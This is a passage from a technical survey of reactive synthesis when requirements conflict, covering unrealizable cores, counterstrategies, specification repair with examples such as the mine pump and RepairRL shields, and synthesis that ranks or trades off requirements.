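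Ma'ayan and Maoz found that counterstrategies become hard to read as specifications grow. One student team got a counterstrategy with more than 200 states and said that in such cases they preferred to "change tactics" rather than follow it.

### Unrealizable cores

The other diagnosis is an unrealizable core. With the assumptions held fixed, this is a set of guarantees that no controller can meet together, but that becomes realizable if any one of them is removed. A core narrows down which guarantees allow the environment to win, while a counterstrategy shows how it wins.

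The small tank shows how to read a core. Call the rule that keeps an open valve open for three seconds "hold open" and the corresponding rule for a closed valve "hold closed". The cores depend on the capacity:

| Capacity in litres | Unrealizable cores |
|---|---|
| 3 or less | Never dry, never overflow |
| 4 or 5 | Never dry, never overflow, hold open; and never dry, never overflow, hold closed |
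| 6 or 7 | Never dry, never overflow, hold open |
| 8 or more | None |

At 7 litres, "hold closed" is not in the core, so dropping it would not help. Dropping "hold open" would, because a controller could then close the valve as soon as the level reached 4 litres and meet the remaining requirements. At 5 litres there are two cores, and dropping either hold rule leaves the other conflict in place. An engineer who saw only one core and dropped its hold rule would find on the next check that the specification was still unrealizable.

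*Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) gives a larger example. A lift serves three floors, each with a request button. The lift must start on the first floor, move at most one floor at a time, answer every request, visit every floor infinitely often, and not move up when there are no requests. The specification has six cores, one of which consists of starting on the first floor, not moving up without requests, and visiting the second floor infinitely often. These requirements conflict because the lift can never leave the first floor if nobody ever presses a button.

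The rule against moving up without requests is the only one that appears in all six cores, so an engineer who wants to make the specification realizable by removing or weakening a single guarantee has to change this one. But the rule isn't necessarily mistaken, and an engineer might prefer to keep an idle lift where it is and give up the requirement to visit every floor, which means changing several guarantees.

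### QuickCore and Punch

A tool finds a core by removing guarantees and checking realizability again. This works because unrealizability is monotonic, meaning that adding guarantees to an unrealizable set never makes it realizable. Earlier tools used a general method called delta debugging (DDMin). It splits the set into parts and looks for a part that is unrealizable by itself, or one it can remove while the rest stays unrealizable. If it finds neither, it splits the set more finely.

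Maoz and Shalom's QuickCore algorithm uses the structure of GR(1) to make these checks cheaper:

1. It removes all liveness guarantees and checks the rest. If the rest is realizable, a core needs at least one liveness guarantee, and QuickCore uses DDMin to find a minimal set of them. If the rest is still unrealizable, QuickCore discards the liveness assumptions too, because the environment can win in finitely many steps and assumptions about the infinite future no longer matter.
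2. It uses DDMin again to minimize the safety guarantees.
3. It computes the winning region once and uses it to test the initial conditions one by one.

QuickCore handles the liveness guarantees first because a check with fewer of them is typically much faster. In the lift example, it first picks out the visits to the second floor, then the rule against moving up without requests, and finally the starting floor.

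Maoz and Shalom tested the algorithm on 70 unrealizable specifications. Third-year students had written 40 of them for Lego robots, 14 in a set from 2015 and 26 in a set from 2017. The other 30 were artificially enlarged versions of two hardware designs, a bus arbiter and a buffer. The table gives QuickCore's running time as a fraction of DDMin's, averaged over specifications grouped by how long DDMin took:

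| Specifications | Up to 0.1 s | 0.1–1 s | 1–10 s | 10–100 s | Over 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 2015 | 0.79 | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| Robots, 2017 | 1.38 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| Hardware | 1.53 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

QuickCore was slower than DDMin only on some of the easiest problems, where both finish almost immediately. On the hardest robot specifications, it was more than 60 times as fast. The median reduction in the number of checks was only 11 to 20 per cent, so most of the speedup probably comes from faster individual checks. The median core contained less than a fifth of all the guarantees.

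Punch, the second algorithm, finds all the cores. It computes one core and then removes each of that core's guarantees in turn from the full specification. If the specification becomes realizable, the guarantee belongs to every core. If it stays unrealizable, there is another core without that guarantee, and Punch searches the reduced specification in the same way. It cannot miss a core, because any other core lacks at least one guarantee of the first. Finding the guarantees common to all cores takes only one core computation and one check for each guarantee in that core.

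Of the 40 robot specifications, 28 had more than one core (8 of the 14 from 2015 and 20 of the 26 from 2017), and four had at least 100. Punch found every core of the 2015 specifications within 100 seconds and finished 22 of the 26 from 2017 within ten minutes, but it finished at most six of the 30 hardware designs in that time. The number of cores can grow exponentially with the number of guarantees, so no algorithm can list them all quickly in every case.

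Maoz and Shalom did not test whether engineers find cores useful, and students' specifications may not resemble those of practising engineers. Ma'ayan and Maoz's participants were also students, but their messages describe how they used cores. About 12 per cent of the specifications they committed were unrealizable. One team working on the junction learned from a core that it could not guarantee that cars eventually drive if the fog was constant, so it added the assumption that the fog lifts again and again. The next core involved permanent road works, and the one after that involved fog followed by road works. Another team got a core of 14 guarantees spread across its specification and found it little help. Several teams began adding one guarantee at a time and checking realizability after each, to see which one caused a conflict.

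### Controllers that win by blocking the environment

A specification can also pass the realizability check for the wrong reason. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) demonstrates this with a robot in a maze of two rows and three columns, where walls separate the rows except in the middle column. The robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often, but a second robot, controlled by the environment, could prevent this by parking in the middle. The specification therefore assumes that the second robot visits the other two corners infinitely often, which means that it always clears the passage eventually.

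The synthesis tool slugs returned a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to move to the upper row, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption fails and the first robot has no further obligations. If the second robot doesn't start moving at once, the first one blocks it by parking in the middle.

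A specification is non-well-separated if the controller can force the environment to break the specification's assumptions. Maoz and Ringert (2016) examined 79 specifications in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* and found the problem to be common. Their tool computes a core, which is a minimal set of assumptions that the controller can force the environment to break.

The mistake is often in the timing of an assumption. A team in Ma'ayan and Maoz's study assumed that a robot's engine fault would disappear in the same step that the robot reached its base. But in each step the environment chooses its inputs before the robot chooses its move, so the robot could violate the assumption by driving to the base. The team fixed this by letting the fault disappear one step later. Others discovered the problem only when they ran a controller and saw that it didn't meet its guarantees.

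Majumdar and colleagues' remedy is to require that, after every finite history, the environment can still fulfil its liveness assumptions. This requirement concerns what could still happen, not only what does happen in a single run, so engineers can't add it as another temporal rule and have to build it into the synthesis algorithm. The modified algorithm has the same quadratic worst-case bound as ordinary GR(1) synthesis, and in the maze it produces a controller that makes the robot wait its turn. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, similarly synthesize "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, and give faster tests for the fault.

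### Tools in 2025 and 2026

Of current tools, Spectra offers the most help with contradictions. It handles GR(1) and constructs that reduce to it, such as counters and common patterns like "every request gets a response". It computes counterstrategies and cores, and checks for non-well-separation.

Requirements that don't fit GR(1) need a tool for full LTL. Spot's *ltlsynt* accepts LTL formulas, formulas in the hardware language PSL, and the format used by SYNTCOMP, the annual synthesis competition. It prints "REALIZABLE" or "UNREALIZABLE" and outputs a controller only if one exists. An engineer can still find cores with such a tool, because DDMin and Punch need only yes-or-no answers.

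Strix, another tool for full LTL, builds the parity game piece by piece and stops as soon as either player can win in the part it has built. It dominated the competition's LTL tracks for years, until SemML won the realizability tracks. SemML also builds the game piece by piece, but uses machine learning to choose which part to explore next. Křetínský and colleagues explain that a wrong prediction only slows the search, because an exact solver still decides who wins.

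According to *Natural Synthesis* (2026), *ltlsynt* won the 2025 competition by solving 1,297 problems, two more than SemML. The paper reports that GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of the competition's 1,586 problems with two rounds of feedback from a model checker. The language model writes a circuit, and the checker either proves it correct or returns a counterexample for the model to use in its next attempt. If the specification is unrealizable, the model has to write the environment's strategy as a circuit, which the checker verifies in the same way, so every verdict of "unrealizable" comes with a counterstrategy. If the model finds neither a controller nor a counterstrategy, the engineer gets no verdict, whereas an exact tool would reach one given enough time and memory.

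## Repairing the specification by changing assumptions or weakening guarantees

An engineer can make contradictory requirements realizable by assuming more about the environment or by requiring less of the controller. The mine pump is a good test of both remedies, because each has an obvious price. In the version used by Georgescu and colleagues, its specification has two guarantees and two assumptions:

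$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Guarantee 1:}\quad &G(\text{highwater}\rightarrow X\,\text{pump})\\
\text{Guarantee 2:}\quad &G(\text{methane}\rightarrow X\,\neg\text{pump})\\
\text{Assumption 1:}\quad &G\big((Y\,\text{pump}\wedge\text{pump})\rightarrow X\,\neg\text{highwater}\big)\\
\text{Assumption 2:}\quad &G(\neg\text{highwater}\vee\neg\text{methane})
\end{aligned}
$$

The operator $Y$, for "yesterday", refers to the previous step. Assumption 1 therefore means that two consecutive steps of pumping bring the water below the danger mark. Assumption 2 means that high water and methane never occur together.

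The specification is realizable only because of assumption 2. Without it, the environment can make both guarantees apply on its first move. Assumption 1 does not prevent this, because the pump has not yet run for two steps.

### Adding an assumption

Most methods for finding a missing assumption work in a loop, according to Kress-Gazit and Torfah. The tool computes a counterstrategy, extracts an assumption that rules it out, adds it to the specification and checks realizability again. If the environment can still win, the tool repeats the process. For the mine pump, one round is enough. The counterstrategy raises both inputs in the same step, and forbidding that at every step gives assumption 2.

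Some methods derive an assumption directly from the game by removing as few of the environment's moves as possible, then requiring the environment to keep making some of the remaining ones. Ye and Ruess instead derive it from a logical proof that two rules conflict. In their example, input $a$ requires output $b$ at the next step, and $b$ may never hold twice in a row. A sensible repair is to assume $G(a\rightarrow X\,\neg a)$, which means that $a$ never holds twice in a row either.

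Usually, many different assumptions would make a specification realizable. The mine pump specification is also realizable if there is never any methane, but a controller built on that assumption is useless in a gassy mine. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György note in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* that engineers typically want the weakest assumptions that ensure realizability, meaning those that rule out the least environment behavior.

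Assumption 2 is the weakest possible assumption that mentions only water and gas. High water and methane never occur together in any run that satisfies both guarantees, so any such assumption must exclude at least that combination. Choosing a weak assumption keeps an engineer from excluding more than necessary, but even the weakest one here excludes the case in which the mine may flood or explode.

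Kress-Gazit and Torfah warn that an added assumption may be unrealistic. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) describes the risk that engineers write assumptions to make a specification realizable rather than to describe the plant. One way to guard against this is to ask what makes the assumption true. If an arbiter's specification assumes that a data bus always becomes available again, engineers can check the bus's design. They can't do the same for an assumption that a mine stays free of gas while the water is high, because no known mechanism ensures it.

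### Weakening a guarantee

The other remedy is to allow high water and methane to coincide but change what the controller must do when they do. The crudest change is to delete a guarantee. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel tried this on a slightly different version of the specification, in which the pump reacts within the same step. Synthesis produced a controller that ran the pump continuously when they deleted the methane rule, and one that never ran it when they deleted the water rule.

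A better repair keeps the water rule wherever it doesn't conflict with the methane rule:

$$G\big((\text{highwater}\wedge\neg\text{methane})\rightarrow X\,\text{pump}\big).$$

This is realizable without assumption 2, and it changes the controller's obligations only when water and methane are both high.

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel weaken a rule of the form "whenever A, then B" in three ways. They add a condition to A, as here, add an alternative to B, or require B only eventually. The third edit worked for the trains and the arbiter, but it isn't enough on its own for the pump. If the rule becomes $G(\text{highwater}\rightarrow F\,\text{pump})$, the environment can still win by keeping methane in the mine forever, so the engineer would also have to add an assumption that the gas clears.

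The methane rule could yield instead:

$$G\big((\text{methane}\wedge\neg\text{highwater})\rightarrow X\,\neg\text{pump}\big).$$

There is no logical reason to prefer one repair to the other. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel illustrate this by writing the two original guarantees with bare letters, as $G(a\rightarrow X\,c)$ and $G(b\rightarrow X\,\neg c)$. In this form, nobody could say which matters more. The choice is easy once we know that $b$ stands for methane and $c$ for a pump that may ignite it. They conclude that an algorithm should keep both repairs and leave the decision to a "domain-aware stakeholder".

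That person has to compare what happens when each rule is broken. An explosion is immediate and nobody can undo it. Water rises more slowly, which leaves time to evacuate, so the water rule should be weakened. The repaired specification then allows the mine to flood for as long as the methane stays. Someone still has to plan for that, perhaps with better ventilation or an evacuation alarm.

Engineers often resolve such a conflict when they write the requirements, before any tool finds it. The mine pump model in *Temporal Property-driven Design Space Exploration with Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fabarisov and Cordy, 2026) requires pumping only when the water is high and the methane is below a safe level, so the water and methane rules never conflict. After stopping for methane, the pump may restart only when the gas has fallen below a restart threshold and the controller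 has restart permission.

### AuRUS and the search for small edits

*Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) presents AuRUS, a tool that changes both assumptions and guarantees. AuRUS is a genetic algorithm that randomly alters and recombines a population of candidate specifications and keeps the best. Alterations include swapping one variable for another, or "eventually" for "next".

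The first candidates add standard assumptions to the original specification, for example that some input occurs again and again, or that the inputs never all occur at once. The mine pump's only inputs are high water and methane, so the second of these is assumption 2, and the search starts with the most dubious repair among its first candidates.

AuRUS scores each candidate on three things. The first is whether it is realizable, with partial credit if it is merely satisfiable. The second is how many subformulas it shares with the original. The third is how much of the original behaviour it preserves, which AuRUS estimates by model counting, that is, by counting the sequences of up to $k$ steps that satisfy a formula. If $\#(S,k)$ is this count for the original specification $S$, the similarity of a candidate $S'$ is

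$$\frac12\left(\frac{\#(S\wedge S',k)}{\#(S,k)}+\frac{\#(S\wedge S',k)}{\#(S',k)}\right).$$

The mine pump's guarantees are simple enough to calculate similarity by hand. There are eight combinations of high water, methane and the next pump setting. The original guarantees allow four of them. Adding "and no methane" to the water rule allows five, and deleting the water rule allows six. Over two successive pump decisions the counts are 16, 25 and 36, so the first repair has a similarity of $\frac12(1+\frac{16}{25})=0.82$ and the deletion only 0.72. The more careful edit scores higher, as it should. But adding "and no high water" to the *methane* rule instead also allows five combinations, so that repair scores 0.82 too.

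Exact counting is slow, so AuRUS approximates the count. For sets of 50 random formulas and sequences of ten steps, the approximation took two seconds and the exact method about 6,000. The two methods ranked the formulas in the same order in nine of the ten sets.

Brizzio and colleagues ran AuRUS ten times on each of 26 unrealizable specifications, and it found at least one repair in every run. For the mine pump specification, it found an average of 481 repairs in about 15 minutes, while random editing found 31. Some of the AuRUS repairs were equivalent to published ones. On four of the harder specifications, AuRUS averaged between 3 and 13 repairs, and random editing did better on three of them. The realizability score mattered most. Without it, the search did about as well as random editing, or worse.

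AuRUS also found many repairs that earlier tools missed, since the tools in the comparison could only add assumptions. An engineer can't practically read 481 specifications, but the similarity scores can list the closest ones first. Brizzio and colleagues say that a domain expert must then decide which are acceptable. The expert can't just take the first one, because the scores don't account for the difference between a flood and an explosion.

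### Learning a repair from a broken assumption

AuRUS works at the design stage, but the environment can also violate the assumptions while a controller is running. *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers* (Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this case. It repairs the specification from the observed behaviour, using reactive synthesis and inductive logic programming, a symbolic learning technique that finds logical rules that fit a set of examples. The method first weakens the assumptions until they allow what happened. If no controller can then meet the guarantees, it weakens those too. On benchmarks from the literature, it found a realizable specification in almost all cases.

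A realizable specification can still be a poor repair. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel give the example of an arbiter that must not grant a resource while it is unavailable, and whose specification assumes that the resource is always available. When the resource became unavailable, the method of Buckworth and colleagues dropped both the assumption and the rule against granting an unavailable resource, so the new arbiter ignored availability. Weakening the assumption to say that the resource always becomes available again would have been enough, and would have preserved every guarantee. The method missed this repair because it stopped at the first one that worked and its search did not include assumptions with "eventually".

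Their own method looks for several repairs and compares them. It prefers stronger guarantees when two repairs have the same assumptions, and stronger assumptions when two have the same guarantees. The second preference reverses the usual advice at the design stage. They reason that a single surprise gives little evidence about what else the environment might do. Several very weak assumptions may each fit it, and choosing the wrong one can mean giving up more guarantees after the next surprise.

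In the case studies, this method found repairs that kept all the original guarantees. This is a problem for the mine pump, because no controller can meet both of its original guarantees once high water and methane have coincided. A repair that keeps both gives the pump no usable instruction in that case.

### A shield that repairs its own specification

Georgescu and colleagues put Buckworth's repair method inside a shield for reinforcement learning. They call the system RepairRL. Alongside the shield, an "environment checker" compares each observed state and transition with the assumptions. When it detects a violation, the system pauses the learned controller and starts the repair, which takes the specification $\langle A,G\rangle$ and the violating history $\tau$ as input:

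1. The learner, a logic programming tool called ILASP, weakens the assumptions $A$ to a new set $A'$ that allows $\tau$.
2. Spectra, the synthesis tool, checks whether the guarantees $G$ are realizable under $A'$.
3. If they are, Spectra returns a new controller, and the repair ends with the guarantees intact.
4. Otherwise the algorithm turns to the guarantees.
5. Spectra computes a counterstrategy for $\langle A',G\rangle$.
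6. The learner uses it to weaken $G$ to $G'$, so that the environment's plan no longer causes a violation. This step may take several rounds, each with a new counterstrategy. The learner tries small changes before large ones.
7. Spectra returns a controller for $\langle A',G'\rangle$, from which the system takes its new shield.

In the mine example, $\tau$ ends with high water and methane together. Line 1 removes assumption 2, line 2 checks the remaining specification and reports it unrealizable, and line 6 adds "and no methane" to the water rule. The description of the algorithm justifies weakening the water rule with an outside premise, that pumping after methane is highly dangerous.

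The soundness theorem has four parts: the new assumptions allow $\tau$, the new specification is realizable, every run that satisfied the old assumptions satisfies the new ones, and every run that satisfied the old guarantees satisfies the new ones. As a corollary, the current state is in the new winning region, so the learned controller has a permitted action when it resumes.

The theorem does not limit how much the repair gives up. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel point out that an empty specification, with no assumptions and no guarantees, meets the same four conditions. The search order in line 6 keeps the repair from going that far, but the theorem doesn't cover that order.

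#### The mine pump experiment

The simulated mine has random water inflow, periods of methane and an electricity price that switches between 1 and 4. The controller receives penalties for pumping, switching the pump and high water, so all rewards are negative. High water and methane never occur together in training, but they can in deployment.

The task also required high water to clear eventually. The realizability check rejected this requirement at first because methane could keep the pump off forever. The designers therefore added the assumption that, infinitely often, the mine is free of methane for two consecutive steps, which is long enough to pump the water down. No finite record can disprove this assumption, so the checker can only warn when a methane-free period is long overdue.

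The learned controllers used DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action, and trained for 200,000 steps with ten random seeds. The comparison included two fixed, non-learning controllers and two algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, that limit violations during training but never block an action. "Compliance" is the share of runs that never violated the methane rule or the repaired water rule.

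| Controller | Compliance in training | Compliance in deployment | Reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, original specification | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed, repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| DQN, no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| DQN, shield without the water rule | 0% | 0% | −669 |
| DQN, shield without the methane rule | 0% | 0% | −814 |
| DQN, shield with both rules, off when they conflict | 100% | 0% | −747 |
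| DQN, adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| CPO | 100% | 1% | −780 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100% | 1% | −691 |

Only two controllers complied in deployment, and the one with the adaptive shield had costs about 25 per cent lower than the one with the fixed shield. The shield with both rules failed even though its runs spent 99 per cent of their time in states where the rules did not conflict. The adaptive shield replaced 19 per cent of the learned controller's actions.

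A comparison with a DQN controller whose shield had the repaired water rule from the start would be useful but is missing. An engineer who put methane first in the original requirements, as Fabarisov and Cordy do, would have had that shield without any repair.

#### The submarine experiment

The second experiment, which does include this comparison, uses the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step under water. In deployment, consumption doubled once the supply fell to 48 of 64 units. The repair dropped the broken assumption. Without it, the submarine could no longer be guaranteed to reach every diver, so the repair removed the guarantees for the two deepest of the four diver levels. It kept the guarantee that the oxygen never runs out.

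All the learned controllers here except CPO and PPO-Lagrangian used PPO, another standard algorithm, and trained for up to ten million steps with five seeds. In deployment, shields based on the old oxygen model kept the submarine supplied in at most 1 per cent of runs, and PPO without a shield always failed. The adaptive shield succeeded in every run, with an average reward of 59. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also never ran out of oxygen, but they were so cautious that they earned only 20 and 22.

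The shield with a specification repaired in advance also succeeded in every run, with a reward of 76. The standard errors were 14 and 20, so the difference in reward between this shield and the adaptive one may be due to chance. Safety in this experiment came from having the right specification. Repair during operation is valuable when nobody foresaw the change, though in both experiments the designers chose the change themselves. Georgescu and colleagues also warn that the repair loop may become too slow for large specifications or frequent repairs.

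### Who may weaken a safety guarantee

RepairRL relaxes safety rules automatically while the plant is running, whereas in an ordinary plant an engineer signs for such a change and can be asked to defend it. Even the submarine's repair, which looks harmless in a video game, would in a real rescue remove the guarantee of help for the people in the deepest water without anyone having approved it.

Georgescu and colleagues reply that the system makes "transparent, human-readable changes to assumptions and guarantees". For Seaquest, it logs the broken assumption, the failed realizability check and each guarantee it removed. This is an advantage over a controller that adapts by retraining, because the change is hard to read from the network's weights. After an accident, an investigator could read the log to see which rule had changed and when.

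But the new shield takes effect before anyone has read the log. Readers can also learn from the log only why the old guarantees could not all be kept, not why one was weakened rather than another. In the mine, that choice depended on a judgement about explosions that the algorithm could not have made. In their 2026 paper, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, who also worked on the adaptive shield, concede much of this objection by sending both repairs to a person.

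Asking a person takes time, though, and there may not be enough. In the simulated mine, at the heaviest inflow and with the pump off, the water rises from the danger mark to its maximum in four steps. Water keeps flowing in even if the learned controller is paused, and the pump has to be either on or off while the solver runs.

The engineer can instead make the decision in advance. For the mine, the engineer would forbid the software to weaken the methane rule but allow it to add conditions to the water rule. The software then applies a judgement that someone has already approved. If it can't resolve a conflict within those limits, it should switch the pump off and call an operator.

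## Ranking requirements and trading them off

An engineer can keep contradictory requirements as written and have a tool build the controller that comes closest to meeting them. *Synthesis from Incompatible Specifications* (Černý, Gopi and colleagues, 2012) argues for this because edited requirements are hard to maintain. Suppose the two-process arbiter must grant each request in the same step, and an extra rule settles ties in favour of process 1. If process 1 later needs its grants one step after each request, the engineer must also rewrite the tie-break rule, because a tie now arises when process 1 requested in the previous step and process 2 requests in this one.

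For these two processes, the "closest" controller can differ depending on whether closeness is defined by a strict order, a set of graded values or a long-run average.

### Strict priorities

With strict priorities, the engineer lists the requirements from most to least important. The tool goes down the list and keeps each requirement that a controller can meet together with all those already kept. For safety rules, the tool solves the game for the first rule, then solves it for the second rule inside the resulting winning region, and so on. If adding a rule leaves the starting state outside the new winning region, the tool drops that rule.

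Suppose the arbiter's requirements are ranked with mutual exclusion first, immediate grants for process 1 second, and immediate grants for process 2 third. The first two are realizable together, but adding the third makes the set unrealizable, so the tool drops it. The controller then never has to serve process 2, even in steps when process 1 requests nothing. An engineer who wants process 2 served in those steps has to add that as a separate requirement.

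*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general search for tasks that end, such as a robot's tour of some rooms. Each objective has a value between 0 and 1. The tool tries sets of objectives in descending order of total value, solves a game for each set, and stops at the first set it can guarantee. A strict order is the special case with values 1, ½, ¼ and so on, because each value is larger than the sum of all the later ones.

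Fixing the set of requirements in advance can mean satisfying fewer of them. In one example, a robot should visit five equally valuable rooms. One path always leads to room 1. On the other path, the environment determines whether the robot can visit rooms 2 and 3 or rooms 4 and 5. "Max-guarantee" synthesis picks the first path, since room 1 is the only room that can be guaranteed beforehand. "Max-observation" synthesis picks the second, where the robot visits two rooms in either case. An incremental version also maximizes what the robot can still ensure after every history, so it does better whenever the environment's behavior turns out to be favorable.

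Cao and colleagues tested these methods on 1,145 unrealizable specifications from the synthesis competition, each with 2 to 50 requirements. Each method solved between 1,005 and 1,060 of them on a laptop, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. Max-observation ensured a higher value than max-guarantee in only 16 cases, so committing to a fixed set of requirements rarely lowered the worst-case value on these benchmarks.

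An engineer may want to know which sets of requirements are achievable before ranking them. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026) gives a method, again for tasks that end, that computes every maximal achievable set in a single pass. It is up to a hundred times as fast as trying the sets one by one. The arbiter's three requirements would have three maximal sets, one for each pair.

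Černý and colleagues point out that priorities can't specify the ratio in which requirements are violated. If both processes request at every step, a strict order gives every grant to the same process. The engineer may instead want the two processes to miss equally many grants, or process 1 to miss twice as many as process 2.

### Hard and soft requirements

Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2019), in *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, divide the requirements into hard ones, which the controller must always meet, and soft ones, which it should meet as far as possible. In the basic version, each soft requirement has the form $G\,\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is a safety property. It receives the best grade that the controller can guarantee on every run:

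| What the controller guarantees | Formula | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| $\varphi$ holds at every step | $G\,\varphi$ | (1, 1, 1) |
| $\varphi$ holds at every step from some point on | $FG\,\varphi$ | (1, 1, 0) |
| $\varphi$ holds again and again | $GF\,\varphi$ | (1, 0, 0) |
| None of these | – | (0, 0, 0) |

The method adds the grades of all soft requirements position by position. It compares two controllers by the first number in their totals, using the second to break ties and the third to break any that remain.

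Consider a restaurant robot with two tables. The hard requirement is that it is never at both tables at once. The soft requirements are that it serves each table in the step after a request:

$$G(\text{req}_1\rightarrow X\,\text{table}_1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad G(\text{req}_2\rightarrow X\,\text{table}_2).$$

In the worst case, both tables request at every step. A robot that always favours table 1 gets (1, 1, 1) for that table and (0, 0, 0) for the other, for a total of (1, 1, 1). A robot that alternates gets (1, 0, 0) for each table, for a total of (2, 0, 0). Alternating wins because the method compares the first number first. If it compared the last number first, favouring table 1 would win. Dimitrova and colleagues write that the better choice depends on the application.

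To find the best controller, the tool fixes a maximum number of states and describes all controllers of that size in a large logical formula made up of conditions called clauses. The formula's variables stand for the controller's transitions and outputs. Hard clauses must be true, while soft clauses carry weights. A MaxSAT solver finds values for the variables that make every hard clause true and maximize the total weight of the true soft clauses. If the result isn't good enough, the tool allows more states and tries again.

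Each of the $n$ soft requirements earns a weight of $n^2$ if it holds "again and again", $n$ if it holds "from some point on" and 1 if it holds "at every step". A requirement that holds at every step earns all three. With two tables the weights are 4, 2 and 1, so alternating between the tables scores $4+4=8$ and always favouring one scores $4+2+1=7$. The solver found an optimal controller with three states. For a given controller size, a single MaxSAT problem covers all $4^n$ combinations of grades.

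Requiring $\text{req}_1\rightarrow X\,\text{table}_1$ to hold "again and again" is weaker than it appears, because the condition is true at every step in which table 1 requests nothing. A robot that serves a table only after several requests in a row therefore earns this grade, although it might never serve a table that makes only occasional requests. Dimitrova and colleagues also let the engineer supply other relaxations, and $G(\text{req}_1\rightarrow F\,\text{table}_1)$ would require every request from table 1 to be served eventually. The engineer can also set the weights or rank the soft requirements in a strict order.

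#### Experiments with a museum robot and a power network

In the first experiment, a robot guides visitors around a museum with eight locations. The hard requirements are that it must keep visiting two exhibitions and the entrance in order, and must collect a key from the staff office before it enters the second exhibition. The soft requirements are to avoid the office, the library between the exhibitions, and the passage between them when it is occupied.

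No controller with up to six states met the hard requirements. With eight states, the solver took 16 minutes to find one that did, which scored 31 out of 39. With ten states, the solver reached the one-hour limit without a result.

With three soft requirements, the weights are 9, 3 and 1. The robot's score is $31=3\times9+3+1$, so one soft requirement holds at every step and the other two hold only again and again. The robot never enters the library, but it takes the passage even when it is occupied. It can also keep going back to the office, although it needs the key only once. A controller that entered the office only once would score 34. Dimitrova and colleagues note that better controllers exist but need more states.

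The second experiment connects three or four generators to between two and eight loads, and any one generator may fail. Supplying the critical loads is a hard requirement, and supplying the others is a soft one. Some problems add soft rules against frequent switching. With four-state controllers, each of the twelve problems took less than four seconds, after up to 210 seconds spent translating the formulas into automata. With eight states, nine of the twelve reached the one-hour limit. The two problems with the most soft requirements (17 and 23) reached the limit with six states. Larger controllers might not have helped much, since none of the ten problems that finished with six states scored higher than with four.

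### Measuring the distance to each requirement

Černý and colleagues' simulation distances measure how often a requirement fails, which the grades do not. They write each requirement as a small state machine and compare the controller with it step by step. An error model assigns a penalty whenever the controller produces an output that the requirement does not allow. The distance is the long-run average penalty per step on the worst possible sequence of inputs.

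One example is a two-process arbiter. Each process has a requirement that the controller grant its requests in the same step and grant nothing when there are no requests. The penalty is 1 for every step in which a request is still waiting and 1 for every unnecessary grant.

The first controller grants any lone request and favours process 1 in a tie. It never breaks process 1's requirement, so its distance from that requirement is 0. The worst input for process 2 is a tie at every step. Process 2 then never gets a grant and the penalty is 1 at each step, so the controller's distance from process 2's requirement is 1.

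A second controller grants the resource to each process in turn, whether or not anyone has requested it. If both processes constantly request it at the same time, each misses every other grant, for an average penalty of ½. An input with no requests is worse, because every grant is then unnecessary and breaks both requirements, making both distances 1.

The third controller grants lone requests at once and alternates only when requests coincide. Steps without requests now incur no penalty, and the worst input is a constant tie, in which each process is passed over at every other step. Both distances are therefore ½. The controller also has to remember which process it passed over and grant it the resource at the next step. Otherwise, a single tie followed by no further requests would leave one request waiting forever, with a penalty of 1 per step.

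No controller can bring both distances below ½. In a constant tie, at least one process misses its grant at every step, so the two average penalties add up to at least 1.

Changing the penalties changes the comparison. The table gives the distances for process 1 and process 2:

| Controller | Waiting 1, unnecessary grant 1 | Waiting 2, unnecessary grant 1 | Waiting 1, unnecessary grant 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
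| Favours process 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Alternates blindly | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 10 and 10 |
| Alternates only in ties | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

The synthesis algorithm minimizes the larger of the two distances. In the middle column it could return either alternating controller, even though one of them grants the resource when nobody wants it.

Penalties can also express unequal tolerance for waiting. If the penalty per step of waiting is 2 for process 2 and 1 for process 1, the best response to a constant tie is to grant process 2 the resource in two steps out of three. Process 1 then misses two thirds of its grants at a penalty of 1 each, and process 2 misses one third at a penalty of 2 each, so both distances are ⅔.

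For a fixed number of requirements, deciding whether some controller stays within a given distance of each one is coNP-complete. The method of Černý and colleagues uses binary search over thresholds to find a controller within a fixed margin of the best, which takes nondeterministic exponential time. These bounds are in terms of the size of the requirements' state machines rather than their formulas, so they aren't directly comparable with the doubly exponential time of LTL synthesis.

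Small changes in the error model, which sets the penalties for violating each requirement, can produce very different designs. Černý and colleagues synthesized codes for sending three-bit messages over a channel that may flip one transmitted bit. The two conflicting requirements were to send only three bits and to decode the message correctly. A high penalty for wrong bits gave a six-bit code that always decodes correctly, while a high penalty for extra bits gave a three-bit code with no error protection. A base penalty of 10 for both gave a five-bit code that sends the most important bit three times and leaves the other two unprotected.

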